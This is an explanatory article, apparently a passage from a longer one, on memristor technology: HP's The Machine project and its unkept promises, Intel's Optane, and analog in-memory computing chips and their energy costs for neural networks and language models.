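According to Hayes, HP favoured a crossbar layout, in which one set of parallel wires runs across the chip, a second set runs over it at right angles, and titanium dioxide lies between them. Every crossing is a memristor, and the chip selects one by choosing its row and column. A DRAM cell needs a transistor and a capacitor, whereas a crossbar cell takes up only the space where two wires cross. Williams expected wires about 4 nanometres wide, with several crossbars stacked. If the gaps were as wide as the wires, a square centimetre of a single layer would hold about 1.6 trillion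 bits, or 200 gigabytes. The memory would use energy only to read and write data, not to hold it.

Some physicists deny that HP found Chua's missing element. *Nature* published the result under the title "The missing memristor found", but *The Missing Memristor* (2012) argues that the component Chua originally proposed may be impossible to build, and that Chua responded to HP's device by changing the definition. *Fundamental Issues and Problems in the Realization of Memristors* (Meuffels and Soni, 2012) objects to HP's model on electrochemical grounds. Critics also argue that if the resistance depended only on the charge that had passed, thermal noise would slowly erase the memory. Real devices keep their state because of an energy barrier that Chua's 1971 equation doesn't include. Chua told Physics World that he was "truly impressed" by HP's result, and he later argued that all memories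 based on switching resistance are memristors. Hayes adds that the theory let engineers simulate circuits containing such devices, whose odd behaviour others had reported for decades. Researchers have kept looking for a memristor in the strict sense. A 2019 paper that announced a "real memristor" was retracted, and *An experimental demonstration of the memristor test* (2021) lists the retraction. The dispute matters little for a memory chip, which only needs two resistances that can be set, read and kept.

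### The plan of 2014

Ordinary computers keep data in two places. Disks and flash chips hold a lot and keep it without power, but they are slow. DRAM is at least 10,000 times faster, but it holds less and loses its data when the power goes off. Programs therefore keep copying data between the two. According to MIT Technology Review, HP estimated that about a third of the code in typical data-analysis software does only this copying. Martin Fink, HP's chief technology officer, thought that memristors could be as fast as DRAM and as dense and durable as flash, so that one memory could replace both.

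The Machine was to have three new features: specialised processors that each handled the work they did best, one large pool of memristor memory that they all shared, and optical fibres connecting the two, so that even distant parts of the pool would be quick to reach. HP had also designed an optical network for the inside of a processor chip. Fink promised a great deal more data at "orders of magnitude less energy" per bit, according to The Register's *HP starts a memristor-based space program to launch ... THE MACHINE*. A phone might hold 100 terabytes. A large version would hold 160 petabytes and reach any byte of it in under 250 nanoseconds. Light travels only about 50 metres through fibre in that time, and since the signal has to go there and back, the memory could be at most 25 metres from the processor, even if the electronics at both ends caused no delay.

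The project was unusual for a company in HP's position. HP's server sales were falling, and its research budget of $3.4 billion was well below IBM's $5.4 billion. It also didn't make memory chips and relied on the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix for them, having signed an agreement with it in 2010.

### Promised dates and what happened

HP had already missed several dates for memristor memory when it announced The Machine. The table below lists those dates, along with later ones from Scientific American's *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon*, TechRadar's *HP's 'The Machine' changes its spots*, and The Register's *RIP HPE's The Machine product, 2014-2016*.

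| Year of promise | What HP promised | What happened | Source of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Memristor devices on the market in 2014 | None | Scientific American |
| 2011 | A replacement for flash in summer 2013 | In 2012 HP moved the date to 2014, and missed that too | The Register |
| 2013 | Memristor drives of 100 terabytes in 2018 | None | The Register |
| 2014 | Memristor memory modules in 2016 | None | Scientific American |
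| 2014 | The new design in products in 2019 | HP's successor company dropped the product in 2016 | Scientific American |
| 2015 | A prototype with up to 320 terabytes in 2016, using DRAM | A small prototype in 2016, and one with 160 terabytes in 2017 | TechRadar |
| 2015 | Optical links around 2020, as the last part to be ready | Optical links worked in the 2016 prototype | MIT Technology Review |
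| 2016 | "True" non-volatile memory in servers in 2018–2019 | Servers with Intel's Optane memory in 2019, but no memristors | The Register |

Williams and Fink later told MIT Technology Review that people had misinterpreted the remarks about 2013. Even without that date, the record is poor.

In 2015 HP decided to go ahead without memristors. Fink conceded they "are not there yet", and the company told TechRadar that the first prototypes would use only DRAM. It planned to substitute other memories as they matured, but still believed the memristor would win in the end. Later that year HP split in two, and The Machine went to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers.

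HPE showed the first prototype of The Machine in November 2016. It contained no memristors (Feldman, 2016, *HPE Unveils Prototype of "The Machine"*). At about the same time, HPE announced that it would not sell The Machine as a complete computer. It planned to use parts of the technology in its other machines instead. An HPE slide that The Register glimpsed at a briefing in London listed the project's goal as "demonstrate progress, not develop products".

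The larger prototype of 2017 had 1,280 processor cores and 160 terabytes of DRAM, according to Scientific American's *HPE Debuts Its Next-Gen Computer*. TOP500's *HPE Unveils New Prototype of Memory Driven Computer* adds that the memory was spread over 40 nodes with ThunderX2 processors. Because the processors were general-purpose server chips from another company and the memory was DRAM, the optical links were the only one of the three planned features to arrive more or less as announced. Each optical module carried up to 1.2 terabits a second, a fortieth of the 6 terabytes (48 terabits) a second that Fink had mentioned in 2014 for the fibre between a processor and a memory cube. HPE still planned to test phase-change memory next and memristors after that.

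### What HPE's speed-ups measured

With the 2016 prototype, HPE announced that its approach, now called "memory-driven computing", ran financial models up to 8,000 times faster than conventional computers. It claimed speedups of 300 times for similarity search, 100 for graph inference and 15 for in-memory analytics. Feldman complained that HPE gave too little detail to tell which technology produced the speedups.

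HPE's accounts of where the figures came from also differ. An HPE fact sheet attributes the gains to simulations of the new design, but eWeek's *HPE Demonstrates Memory Based Computing at London Event* reports that HPE had reached the 8,000-fold figure by running new software on existing products, and expected similar results from the prototype once it had more memory. Both accounts can be true, since HPE measured some programs on ordinary servers and simulated or projected others.

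The best-documented case is graph inference. *Billion node graph inference* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2016) describes a program developed at HPE to find malicious websites. It starts from a graph that connects each computer in a company with the sites it has visited, a few of which are known to be safe or malicious. It then estimates whether the other sites are malicious by repeatedly updating each point of the graph from the state of its neighbours. The program ran on a Superdome X, a large server that HPE already sold, with 240 processor cores and ordinary DRAM. It was 162 times as fast as GraphLab, an established program for such tasks, on the same server.

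The whole measured gain therefore came from software. The HPE team wrote its program from scratch and arranged the data so that processors could read them in sequence instead of jumping around in memory. The team also let many threads update the graph at once without locks, which normally stop one thread from changing data that another is using. Dropping the locks alone made the program five to six times as fast. Accuracy didn't suffer, because later rounds corrected the occasional error.

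For The Machine, the team projected a gain of 85 times over GraphLab on the Superdome X. So by HPE's estimate, the new computer would have run the program at about half the speed of the old server, because its shared memory would deliver data more slowly than the server's DRAM. The new design could connect more memory and so hold larger graphs, but the announced hundredfold gain did not depend on that advantage.

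The 8,000-fold speedup claimed for financial models seems to come mainly from doing the work in advance. Banks estimate the value and risk of complex contracts with Monte Carlo simulations, which run through many randomly chosen futures. HPE explains in *3 Things You Can Do Better and Faster with Memory-Driven Computing* that its researchers found a way to "pre-populate some algorithms" in a large memory, so that an hour-long simulation takes seconds. It does not mention how long the preparation takes. An 8,000-fold gain would cut an hour to less than half a second, so the description better fits a gain of hundreds or perhaps a thousand. The figure had nevertheless grown to 10,000 in the slides for *Memory-Driven Computing* (Milojicic, 2018).

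Trading memory for computation in this way is legitimate. In insideHPC's *Memory Driven Computing in the Spotlight at MSST Conference Next Week* (2017), Kimberly Keeton of HPE named it one of the main attractions of very large memory. But it works with any memory that is large and fast enough, including DRAM.

Similarity search is the one case where HP compared a conventional computer with a simulated Machine. The task was to find the five pictures most similar to a given photo among 80 million. MIT Technology Review reported in 2015 that a powerful HP server took about two seconds and the simulation 50 milliseconds, which is 40 times faster. HPE's figure of 300 a year later must come from a different test or baseline, and Milojicic went back to 40 in 2018. The 15-fold gain for in-memory analytics is the smallest of the four. It may come from HPE's adaptation of Spark, a common program for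 analysing large data sets, to a large shared memory.

HPE later had a result from a user, the DZNE, a German institute that studies diseases such as Alzheimer's. The institute cut the time for one step in its analysis of genetic data from 22 minutes to 13 seconds, a factor of 101, and the power use by 60 percent. The software had changed here too, because HPE and the institute's researchers adapted the algorithm together. None of these gains is evidence about memristors, and in the one case with a published breakdown, the new hardware was a disadvantage.

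### Why the memristor chips never came

In 2008 Williams was confident that memristors were "by no means hard to fabricate" and that any chip factory could make them. HP had built its first combined circuit in a plant for inkjet cartridges. He thought the main obstacle was that few people knew how to design circuits with memristors. Making a few working devices did turn out to be easy, but a memory chip needs billions that behave alike, and HP and SK Hynix never achieved that. In 2015 SK Hynix was still sending HP wafers that were good enough for testing individual memristors but not for use in a computer.

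Much of the difficulty is variability. A device's state depends on the positions of a small number of vacancies, which don't move in exactly the same way each time or in each device. They often form a narrow conducting bridge through the film, so a few atoms can change the resistance a lot. New devices also tend to need a stronger initial voltage to create enough vacancies, and this step is hard to control. Slides published by NCCAVS (2008), a group of vacuum-technology specialists, show oxygen escaping from the titanium dioxide during this step and forming bubbles in larger devices.

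Even a low fault rate produces many faulty cells in a large memory. The 160 terabytes of the 2017 prototype would need 1.28 quadrillion cells at one bit per cell, so one faulty cell in a billion would mean about 1.3 million faulty cells. Error correction can handle scattered faults, but it requires extra cells and circuits. A crossbar has another problem that tests of single devices do not reveal. Current intended for one crossing can also flow through neighbouring memristors with low resistance, so the reading of one cell depends on the contents of others. Designers prevent this by adding a selector, a tiny switch, at each crossing, and the selector has to be as reliable as the memristor.

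Endurance mattered more to HP than to companies that only wanted to replace flash, because a program can rewrite the same place in main memory millions of times a second. A cell written every 100 nanoseconds reaches a trillion writes in 28 hours, though a memory can spread the wear over many cells. HP and SK Hynix had published tests in which single memristors survived trillions of switches. Dmitri Strukov, the lead author of HP's 2008 paper, told MIT Technology Review that nobody had yet shown the same for large arrays. Two years later, Scientific American still described making memristors reliably in large numbers as the main problem, and researchers had not settled on the best materials.

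Dense chips of this kind were possible. SanDisk and Toshiba presented a 32-gigabit ReRAM test chip in 2013, which held about as much as a flash chip from a few years earlier. But a new memory has to be cheaper or better than DRAM and flash when it comes out, and those kept improving. Flash makers began to stack cells vertically in 2013, with 24 layers at first and more than 300 by 2025. Stacking gave them the density that Williams had hoped to get from crossbars, and they could do it in existing factories.

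HPE told The Register that its partnership with SK Hynix had run into funding and direction problems because SK Hynix put most of its investment into DRAM and flash. The Register added that a successful memristor would have cut into SK Hynix's DRAM sales. HPE then turned to SanDisk, which was developing ReRAM, but the memory modules HPE expected in 2018 or 2019 did not appear. In July 2017, *Computing for a new era* (Strachan, Hu and colleagues, 2017) still listed memristors as in transfer "from lab to commercial product".

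### 3D XPoint, the memory that did reach the market

Intel and Micron got much further with a similar idea. In July 2015 they announced 3D XPoint, a memory that would be up to 1,000 times as fast as flash, last up to 1,000 times as long, and be ten times as dense as DRAM. It was a crossbar with two layers of cells, and it kept its data without power. The cells were a type of phase-change memory, in which heat changes the resistance of a glassy material by rearranging its atoms. Such a cell is also a memristor by Chua's broad definition.

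Intel sold it under the name Optane, first in drives and from 2019 as memory modules that fit beside DRAM. The first fast drives, in 2017, took about 10 microseconds to respond to a request, compared with 80 to 100 for good flash drives. They were about ten times faster, not 1,000, because the controller, the connection and the software still took almost as long as before, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

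The modules avoided most of that overhead but still took about four times as long as DRAM to respond. *A Prompt Report on the Performance of Intel Optane DC Persistent Memory* (2020) measured about 374 nanoseconds for a random read. For DRAM, *The Preliminary Evaluation of a Hypervisor-based Virtualization Mechanism for Intel Optane DC* (2019) measured 82 nanoseconds with Intel's test program and slightly more with its own method. Several Optane modules together delivered 37.6 gigabytes a second when reading, or 37 percent of DRAM's rate, and 2.9, or 8 percent, when the test also wrote data back. *Basic Performance Measurements of the Intel Optane DC Persistent Memory Module* (2019) found a similar peak for reading, 39.4 gigabytes a second, and found that Optane works internally with blocks of 256 bytes. Processors usually write 64 bytes at a time, so small scattered writes waste most of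 each block.

This was much better than flash, and a module held up to 512 gigabytes, several times as much as a common DRAM module. But Optane was too slow to replace DRAM. Servers with Optane still needed DRAM for the data they used most, and usually flash drives as well, so most buyers had three levels of memory, whereas HP had wanted to merge two into one. Buyers also had to change their software to benefit fully. *Memories of Tomorrow* (Coughlin and Handy, 2017), published two years before the modules went on sale, listed cost, maturity and software support among the open issues for such memories.

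Memory becomes cheap when factories make it in huge numbers, and too few customers bought Optane for that to happen. Micron gave up 3D XPoint in March 2021, when unused capacity at its Utah factory was costing it more than $400 million a year. Intel announced the end of Optane in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory. Intel and Micron had solved the yield and reliability problems that stopped HP, and they owned the factories that HP lacked. HP's memristors might have been faster, as single devices switched in picoseconds, but they would have faced the same competitors with less funding.

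### What remained of the project, and where ReRAM is sold

HP's people had argued from the start that the project would be worthwhile even if The Machine failed. Kirk Bresniker, its chief architect, told Scientific American in 2014 that each part would be useful by itself, because an ordinary computer would benefit from fibre in place of copper or from better memory in its usual slots. Fink also said the project was "not all or nothing".

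They were partly right. HPE helped found the consortium behind Gen-Z, an open standard that lets different kinds of processors share a pool of memory, and about 50 companies joined. Gen-Z did not last, but in 2022 its specifications passed to the group behind Compute Express Link, the standard servers now use for this purpose. HPE also open-sourced much of The Machine's software. AIwire's *HPE’s Memory-Driven Vision Takes Tangible Form* (2018) reports that HPE presented the travel company Travelport, which had installed a Superdome Flex, as its first commercial customer for memory-driven computing. That server offers a very large shared memory, though it owes a lot to SGI, a maker of such machines that HPE bought in 2016. Williams's group also kept working on memristors and used them in a crossbar that multiplies matrices.

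ReRAM did become a product, but in a smaller role than HP planned. As of 2026, manufacturers sell it mostly inside microcontrollers, the small processors that run devices such as sensors, appliances and car parts. Panasonic began selling microcontrollers with ReRAM in 2013. Nordic Semiconductor's nRF54L15, a chip for wireless gadgets, has 1.5 megabytes of it, and Infineon chose ReRAM made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for a line of car microcontrollers. A separate ReRAM chip from Fujitsu's former memory business also holds 1.5 megabytes (12 megabits). The 2017 prototype of The Machine had about 100 million times that capacity in DRAM.

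In these chips ReRAM replaces flash, which is difficult to build next to transistors smaller than about 28 nanometres because it needs high voltages and many extra manufacturing steps. ReRAM cells fit into the wiring above the transistors and add only a few steps. They mainly store the program, which the owner may update a few dozen times over the device's life, so endurance hardly matters. A chip with a few megabytes also needs far fewer good cells than a server does.

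## Memristor chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks

The ReRAM in today's microcontrollers only stores data, and a processor has to fetch it. In-memory computing also uses the same kind of cell for arithmetic. A neural network's weights stay in the cells, the inputs arrive as voltages, and the circuit multiplies and adds. This avoids fetching the weights, which on a GPU serving a single user takes about 150 times as much energy as calculating with them. Several groups have built such chips and measured 4 to 21 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1 to 3 trillion for the GPUs discussed above. However, these chips are small, and their makers have tested them on images and speech rather than on large language models.

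### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

A memristor stores a weight as its conductance, which is the inverse of its resistance and has the unit siemens. Ohm's law provides the multiplication: a voltage V across a conductance G drives a current I = G · V. In a crossbar, each input is a voltage on a row, and each cell sends its current into a column. Kirchhoff's current law provides the addition, because the current leaving a column must equal the sum of the currents entering it. For column j the result is

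I_j = G₁ⱼ · V₁ + G₂ⱼ · V₂ + …

Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 1. The weights for its first output are 5 and 2, and those for its second output are 1 and 4. The correct outputs are 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 12 and 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6. A voltage of 0.1 volts represents an input of 1, and a conductance of 20 microsiemens represents a weight of 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 100 µS, giving 20 µA | 20 µS, giving 4 µA |
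| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 40 µS, giving 4 µA | 80 µS, giving 8 µA |
| Current in the column | 24 µA | 12 µA |

An output of 1 corresponds to 0.1 V × 20 µS = 2 microamperes, so the two currents represent 12 and 6, which are the correct outputs.

Weights can be negative but conductances can't, so designers often use two cells per weight and subtract one column's current from the other's. If the two columns above form such a pair, they hold the weights 5 − 1 = 4 and 2 − 4 = −2. The output is 2 × 4 + 1 × (−2) = 6, which matches the difference of 6 microamperes between the currents.

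Real arrays have a few hundred rows and columns. *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* describes a chip whose cells can each be set to about 255 conductances between 2.55 and 650 microsiemens. An array of 256 by 256 cells performs 65,536 multiplications and nearly as many additions in one read.

### From numbers to currents and back

The rest of the computer is digital, so every multiplication needs conversions before and after it. *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Design for Hyperdimensional Computing Based on Memristive System-on-Chip* (2025) describes these steps in a chip by TetraMem, a Californian start-up. Input converters turn the numbers into voltages. The crossbar turns the voltages into currents, amplifiers turn the currents back into voltages, and output converters turn these into numbers. A small ordinary processor then moves the results to the next array. Each cell also has a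 transistor to select it, which makes the cell much larger than a bare crossing of two wires.

Some chips encode the input in time rather than voltage. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a chip by IBM and the memory maker Micron that applies each 8-bit input as a series of pulses, from the most to the least significant bit. Its output converter counts how many times the column current fills a tiny capacitor. Any charge left over at the end of a pulse would otherwise be lost as a rounding error, so the chip carries it over to the next pulse.

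The output converter uses the most energy. A column that adds up 256 cells with 256 levels each can produce about 65,000 different sums, even if the inputs are only zeros and ones. Trejo Pizzo (2025) calculates in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* that a converter needs 16 bits to tell them all apart. In a common type of converter, each additional bit roughly doubles the energy used. Most chips therefore use coarser converters and accept the rounding errors.

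Converters and control circuits also take up most of the space. In a 2025 ReRAM chip that Narayanan and colleagues list for comparison, the memory array covers about 1.1 of 16.5 square millimetres. The very dense crossbars HP had hoped for would therefore do little to shrink a chip like this.

Large layers create further work. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 16 arrays of 256 rows for each group of outputs, and each array produces only a partial sum. Digital circuits must store, move and add these partial sums. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this a significant overhead for the whole system in *CADC*. Digital circuits also do the steps between layers that are not matrix multiplications.

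The chip must also correct for differences between its cells. To write a weight, a controller applies a pulse, reads the conductance, and repeats with an adjusted pulse until it is close enough to the intended value. During operation, calibration circuits compensate for converters that read too high or too low. The IBM and Micron chip also corrects for charge that its converters miss when they count fast.

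### What the measured chips achieve

The table lists working chips. All figures except those for the SK hynix chip come from Narayanan and colleagues. Efficiency is in trillions of operations per joule, equivalent to the industry's "TOPS per watt". The last column applies this efficiency to the 14 billion operations that a model with 7 billion weights needs for one token.

| Chip | Memory and process | Weights | Test, and accuracy lost compared with software | Efficiency | Energy for 14 billion operations |
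|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog processor, 2022 | NOR flash, 40 nm | 76 million | recognising body poses; loss not specified | 5.2 | 2.7 mJ |
| IBM speech chip, 2023 | phase-change, 14 nm | 8.5 million | speech recognition; 0.9 points | 20 | 0.7 mJ |
| IBM 64-core chip, 2023 | phase-change, 14 nm | 4 million | small images in 10 classes; 0.86 points | 9.8 | 1.4 mJ |
| ReRAM chip, 2025 | ReRAM, 65 nm | 64,000 | handwritten digits; 1.6 points | 20.7 | 0.7 mJ |
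| SK hynix, TetraMem and USC, 2026 | ReRAM, 65 nm | under 1 million | image network; about none compared with 4-bit software | 21.3 or 11.9 | 0.7 or 1.2 mJ |
| IBM and Micron, 2026 | NAND flash, 14 nm | 24 million | small images in 10 or 100 classes; 0.43 or 3.23 points | 4.2 | 3.3 mJ |
| Digital chip, 2026 | SRAM, 16 nm | 128,000 | none specified | 62.8 | 0.2 mJ |

The figures from Narayanan and colleagues cover the arrays and their converters, not complete computers. For the flash chip, the team measured power while the chip repeated a few multiplications in an endless loop. In the image tests, the chip did the matrix multiplications and software did everything else.

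The ReRAM chip that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from SK hynix (HP's former partner), TetraMem and the University of Southern California (USC). TetraMem and SK hynix announced it in July, together with a paper in *Advanced Intelligent Systems*. It has ten small processors with crossbars. One handles depthwise convolution, a step in image recognition that applies a separate small filter to each layer of an image. These filters have only nine weights each and would leave most of a normal crossbar empty, so the designers staggered the cells to run 28 filters at once.

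In *能效是A100十倍！SK海力士發表憶阻器「存算一體」SoC晶片*, 陳 reports that the team could set a memristor to only about 2 bits of precision, but reached the equivalent of 4 bits by using a pair of sub-arrays to compensate for the errors. The chip then ran a small version of MobileNet, an image-recognition network, with 80.36 percent accuracy, about the same as a 4-bit version in software. In *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, Shilov (2026) gives the chip's efficiency as 21.3 trillion operations per joule at a clock rate of 100 megahertz and 11.9 trillion at 400 megahertz. He objects that the test did not show what the whole chip can do, because four of its ten processors were idle.

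The chip's makers claim it is ten times as efficient as Nvidia's A100 GPU. The A100 performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 400 watts, or 1.6 trillion per joule, which makes the memristor chip 8 to 14 times as efficient. But the memristor chip uses 4-bit weights rather than 8-bit ones, and it peaks at 2.54 trillion operations per second. The A100 is about 250 times as fast and can run models thousands of times as large. The memristor chip's natural competitors are low-power chips. Hoye, Hellenbrand and colleagues (2026), in *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics*, put conventional ones at 1 to 10 trillion operations per joule. The 2024 Metis chip, cited by Dalgaty and colleagues, performs 15 trillion per joule and 210 trillion per second. Metis computes digitally inside SRAM and is made with a 12-nanometre process, so the memristor chip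 does well for its older 65-nanometre technology.

An earlier TetraMem chip, the MX100, also used a 65-nanometre process, and *Multi-diseases detection with memristive system on chip* (2024) describes it as the first complete computing chip with 8-bit memristors. In *Real-time signal processing enabled by fused networks on a memristor-based system*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used a memristor chip from the same collaboration to analyse signals as they arrived. TetraMem has since moved to newer processes. In May 2026 it announced that the 22-nanometre MLX200 had passed its first tests, with evaluation kits to follow in the second half of the year. The 12-nanometre MLX300 went to the factory in October. According to Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, it will hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights and has a target of 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule. Nobody has yet measured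 its actual efficiency.

The IBM and Micron chip solves a different problem, the small number of weights that fit on a chip. The companies bonded a 14-nanometre chip containing converters to a wafer of NAND flash, the stacked memory found in solid-state drives. They tested 48 layers of cells, which take turns using the same 2,048 converters. The chip therefore holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, compared with 66,000 for IBM's speech chip and 3,900 for the ReRAM chip of 2025. The 7 billion weights would need about 1,400 square millimetres, a little less than two chips of the largest size that factories can print. With the speech chip's technology, they would need more than 100,000 square millimetres.

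Narayanan and colleagues propose the design for the large fixed weight matrices of language models, but they tested it on images. The design has the lowest efficiency in the table. They expect simpler control circuits to improve it, since their prototype has many features that a product would not need.

New Atlas' *Brain-inspired chip could reduce AI energy use by 70%* describes a single new memristor made at the University of Cambridge, not a chip, so it is much further from a working computer than any of these chips. The device consists of hafnium oxide with added strontium and titanium, and it changes its resistance at an internal boundary instead of growing a conducting bridge. The team reports hundreds of stable resistance levels, much less variation between devices, and switching currents as low as 10⁻¹¹ amperes, about a million times below those of some other oxide memristors.

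The 70 percent saving doesn't follow from these measurements. A low switching current saves energy when the chip writes a weight, but a chip running a finished model mostly reads weights, and the converters use as much energy as before. Very small currents would also be hard to read quickly, because at 10⁻¹¹ amperes, less than one electron on average passes through the cell in 10 nanoseconds. The manufacturing process also needs about 700 °C, which is above the 400 °C limit Trejo Pizzo gives for adding memristors on top of finished transistors.

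### The energy of one token

Trejo Pizzo, an independent researcher, has designed a memristor processor for language models on paper. He estimates that a model with 7 billion weights would need about 0.3 millijoules per token before conversion. The energy of one cell during a read is its conductance times the square of the voltage times the duration. With his values this is

50 µS × (0.2 V)² × 10 ns = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J,

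or 0.02 picojoules. Each weight takes two cells, so 14 billion cells use 0.28 millijoules. (He calls these 14 billion multiplications, but a token needs only 7 billion. The total is still right, because each multiplication uses two cells.)

He writes that converters dominate the energy use but gives no total for this model, so we can estimate one. With 256 rows per array and paired columns subtracted before conversion, each conversion covers 256 weights, so the model's 7 billion weights require 27 million conversions per token. If a converter uses 10 femtojoules for every level it can distinguish, a good value for moderate precision, the estimated energy depends almost entirely on the number of bits.

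| Output converter | Energy per conversion | All conversions for one token | Total with the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.28 mJ |
| 8 bits | 2.6 pJ | 0.07 mJ | 0.35 mJ |
| 12 bits | 41 pJ | 1.1 mJ | 1.4 mJ |
| 16 bits | 655 pJ | 18 mJ | 18 mJ |

With the 16-bit output converters that Trejo Pizzo specifies for arrays of this size with 256-level cells, the total energy is about 65 times his figure for the cells alone. In practice it would be higher, because very precise converters usually need more than 10 femtojoules per level and the estimate leaves out the input converters and the digital circuits. At their measured efficiency, which includes lower-precision converters, real chips would use 0.7 to 3.3 millijoules for the same number of operations, or 2 to 12 times his figure.

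Even 18 millijoules is far less than the 1.5 joules an A100 uses to fetch the weights for a single user. Trejo Pizzo understates this advantage, because he assumes that reading DRAM takes 10 picojoules per byte, about a tenth of what the A100 uses. But 1.5 joules is too high for a fair comparison, because the GPU fetches 16-bit weights and the measured analog chips are only as precise as 3- or 4-bit ones. Fetching 4-bit weights would take a quarter of the energy, 0.37 joules.

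Trejo Pizzo also describes how the converter problem is smaller for language models such as BitNet, whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. The converter for a column of 256 such weights needs about 10 bits instead of 16, and the cells only have to be set to extreme or matching values, which is easy. For a BitNet model with 3 billion weights, he projects 0.2 millijoules per token, compared with 160 millijoules for an H100 serving one user. But developers have to train a model in this form from the start, and most large models use weights that can take more values.

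### Noise, drift and wear

Hu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) identify the main limits of in-memory computing as variation between devices, overhead from the surrounding circuits, slow writes and voltage loss in the wires. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) also lists device variation and the surrounding circuits among the key problems.

Variation and noise make the chips' arithmetic much less precise than a single cell would allow. Trejo Pizzo calculates that a cell could hold about 930 distinct levels if thermal noise were the only limit, and that drift and writing errors reduce this to roughly 256, or 8 bits. But the flash chip's measured products are only as accurate as those of a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights, with a typical error of 4.1 percent of the largest output. Rounding in the converters and resistance in the wires both contribute to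 this error. The resistance lowers the voltage that reaches distant cells, and this voltage loss grows with the size of the array, which is one reason arrays stay small.

Language models tolerate rounding to 4-bit weights fairly well, but analog errors are less predictable. A developer knows exactly how a digital chip rounds a weight, whereas analog errors differ from chip to chip and partly from one read to the next. The flash chip lost only 0.43 percentage points of accuracy when it sorted images into 10 classes, but 3.23 points with 100 classes. Errors that are harmless in an easy task can therefore matter in a harder one, and language models have to choose between tens of thousands of possible tokens.

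Drift is a slow change in a cell's conductance after writing. The conductance is often proportional to t^(−ν), where t is the time since writing and ν is a small number. With ν = 0.01, a cell would lose 13 percent of its conductance between one second and twelve days after writing. If all cells drifted equally, the chip could multiply its results by a correction factor. Using two cells per weight helps against changes that add the same amount to both. Neither method corrects for cells that drift at different rates, so the chip has to rewrite its weights from time to time.

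Training can make a model more tolerant of such errors. Trejo Pizzo proposes running the model on the real chip during training, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights, so that the model learns to work around that chip's permanent faults. However, every chip then needs its own training. Developers can also add random errors while training on ordinary computers, which prepares one model for many chips but cannot adapt it to the faults of a particular one.

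Memristors are much less suited to training large models from scratch. Trejo Pizzo prefers cells made of hafnium oxide, which he says last for a million to a billion writes. Training a large model typically changes every weight hundreds of thousands of times, and each change may take several pulses, so the weaker cells would wear out in a single run. Precision is also a problem because, with 256 levels, the smallest possible change is 0.4 percent of a weight's range, and most changes during training are far smaller.

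Small networks can learn on a memristor chip. *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* reports that training on a chip by Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 8.4 to 92.3 percent. The chip used a thirty-fifth of the energy of a digital accelerator. Recognising such digits is one of the easiest tests in machine learning, so we can infer little about language models from this result.

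### Attention data and large models

Besides its fixed weights, a language model also multiplies by numbers it computes as it runs. For each token, it computes keys and values, which it uses to find and retrieve relevant information when processing later tokens. This retrieval is called attention, and the stored keys and values are called the KV cache. The cache grows with every token and differs for every user.

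By Trejo Pizzo's formula, a model with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096 has 12 × 32 × 4,096² = 6.4 billion weights, close to the 7 billion in the example. Each token adds 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers to the model's cache. After 4,096 tokens, the cache holds more than a billion numbers, and the model reads all of them to produce the next token.

He proposes to keep the keys and values in a special memristor that loses its data within milliseconds, so they would not need to be erased. This would not work for texts of normal length. Even at the 5,000 tokens per second he projects for the BitNet model, 4,096 tokens take 0.8 seconds, and the model still needs the first keys and values at the end.

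Ordinary ReRAM would keep the data, and wear may be less of a problem than one might expect. At 140 tokens per second, a cache for 4,096 tokens fills up every 29 seconds, so cells that survive a million writes would last about 11 months, and cells that survive a billion would outlast the computer. But for every token, the chip would have to set hundreds of thousands of cells precisely, each with several slow pulses. Narayanan and colleagues avoid this by keeping the cache in DRAM and using their flash only for weights.

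Most memristor chips also have too few cells to hold all the weights of a large model. The 7-billion-weight model would need about 110 of the planned MLX300 chips. If the chip by SK hynix, TetraMem and USC has arrays as large as those of the MX100, it holds about 0.6 million cells, and the model would need more than 11,000 such chips. The chips would have to exchange data after every layer. A GPU can run a model of any architecture that fits into its memory and switch to another within seconds or minutes, whereas switching models on a memristor machine is slow because all its cells have to be rewritten.

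### Digital rivals

In-memory computing can also be digital. The SRAM chip in the last row of the table above has digital circuits in its memory array that multiply 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights exactly. It performs 62.8 trillion operations per joule, three times as many as the best analog chips in the table. At that rate, the 7-billion-weight model would need 0.22 millijoules per token, less than Trejo Pizzo's estimate for memristors without any converters.

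SRAM takes up a lot of space. The measured chip holds 128,000 weights, and its efficiency figure leaves out the energy for loading new ones. Keeping all 7 billion weights in place would take about 50,000 square millimetres of such chips, roughly the area of the largest square that fits on a standard silicon wafer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a machine of that size in *Ouroboros*. It would compute inside 54 gigabytes of SRAM on one wafer, enough to hold the weights and KV cache of medium-sized models. They estimate that it would be 4.2 times as energy-efficient on average as the best existing systems, and up to 17 times for a model with 13 billion weights. Nobody has built it, and the design fits about ten times as much SRAM into each square millimetre as the measured chip.

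ReRAM can also work with digital arithmetic. In *MoE Expert Execution in Disaggregated LLM Serving*, Shao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose storing the weights in ReRAM and reading them into ordinary 8-bit multipliers next to it. This design needs no analog converters and adds no analog error, but the weights still have to travel a short distance. They calculate, partly from measurements of how real models use their weights, that moving weights would take one-twentieth of the energy it takes on Nvidia's H20 GPU.

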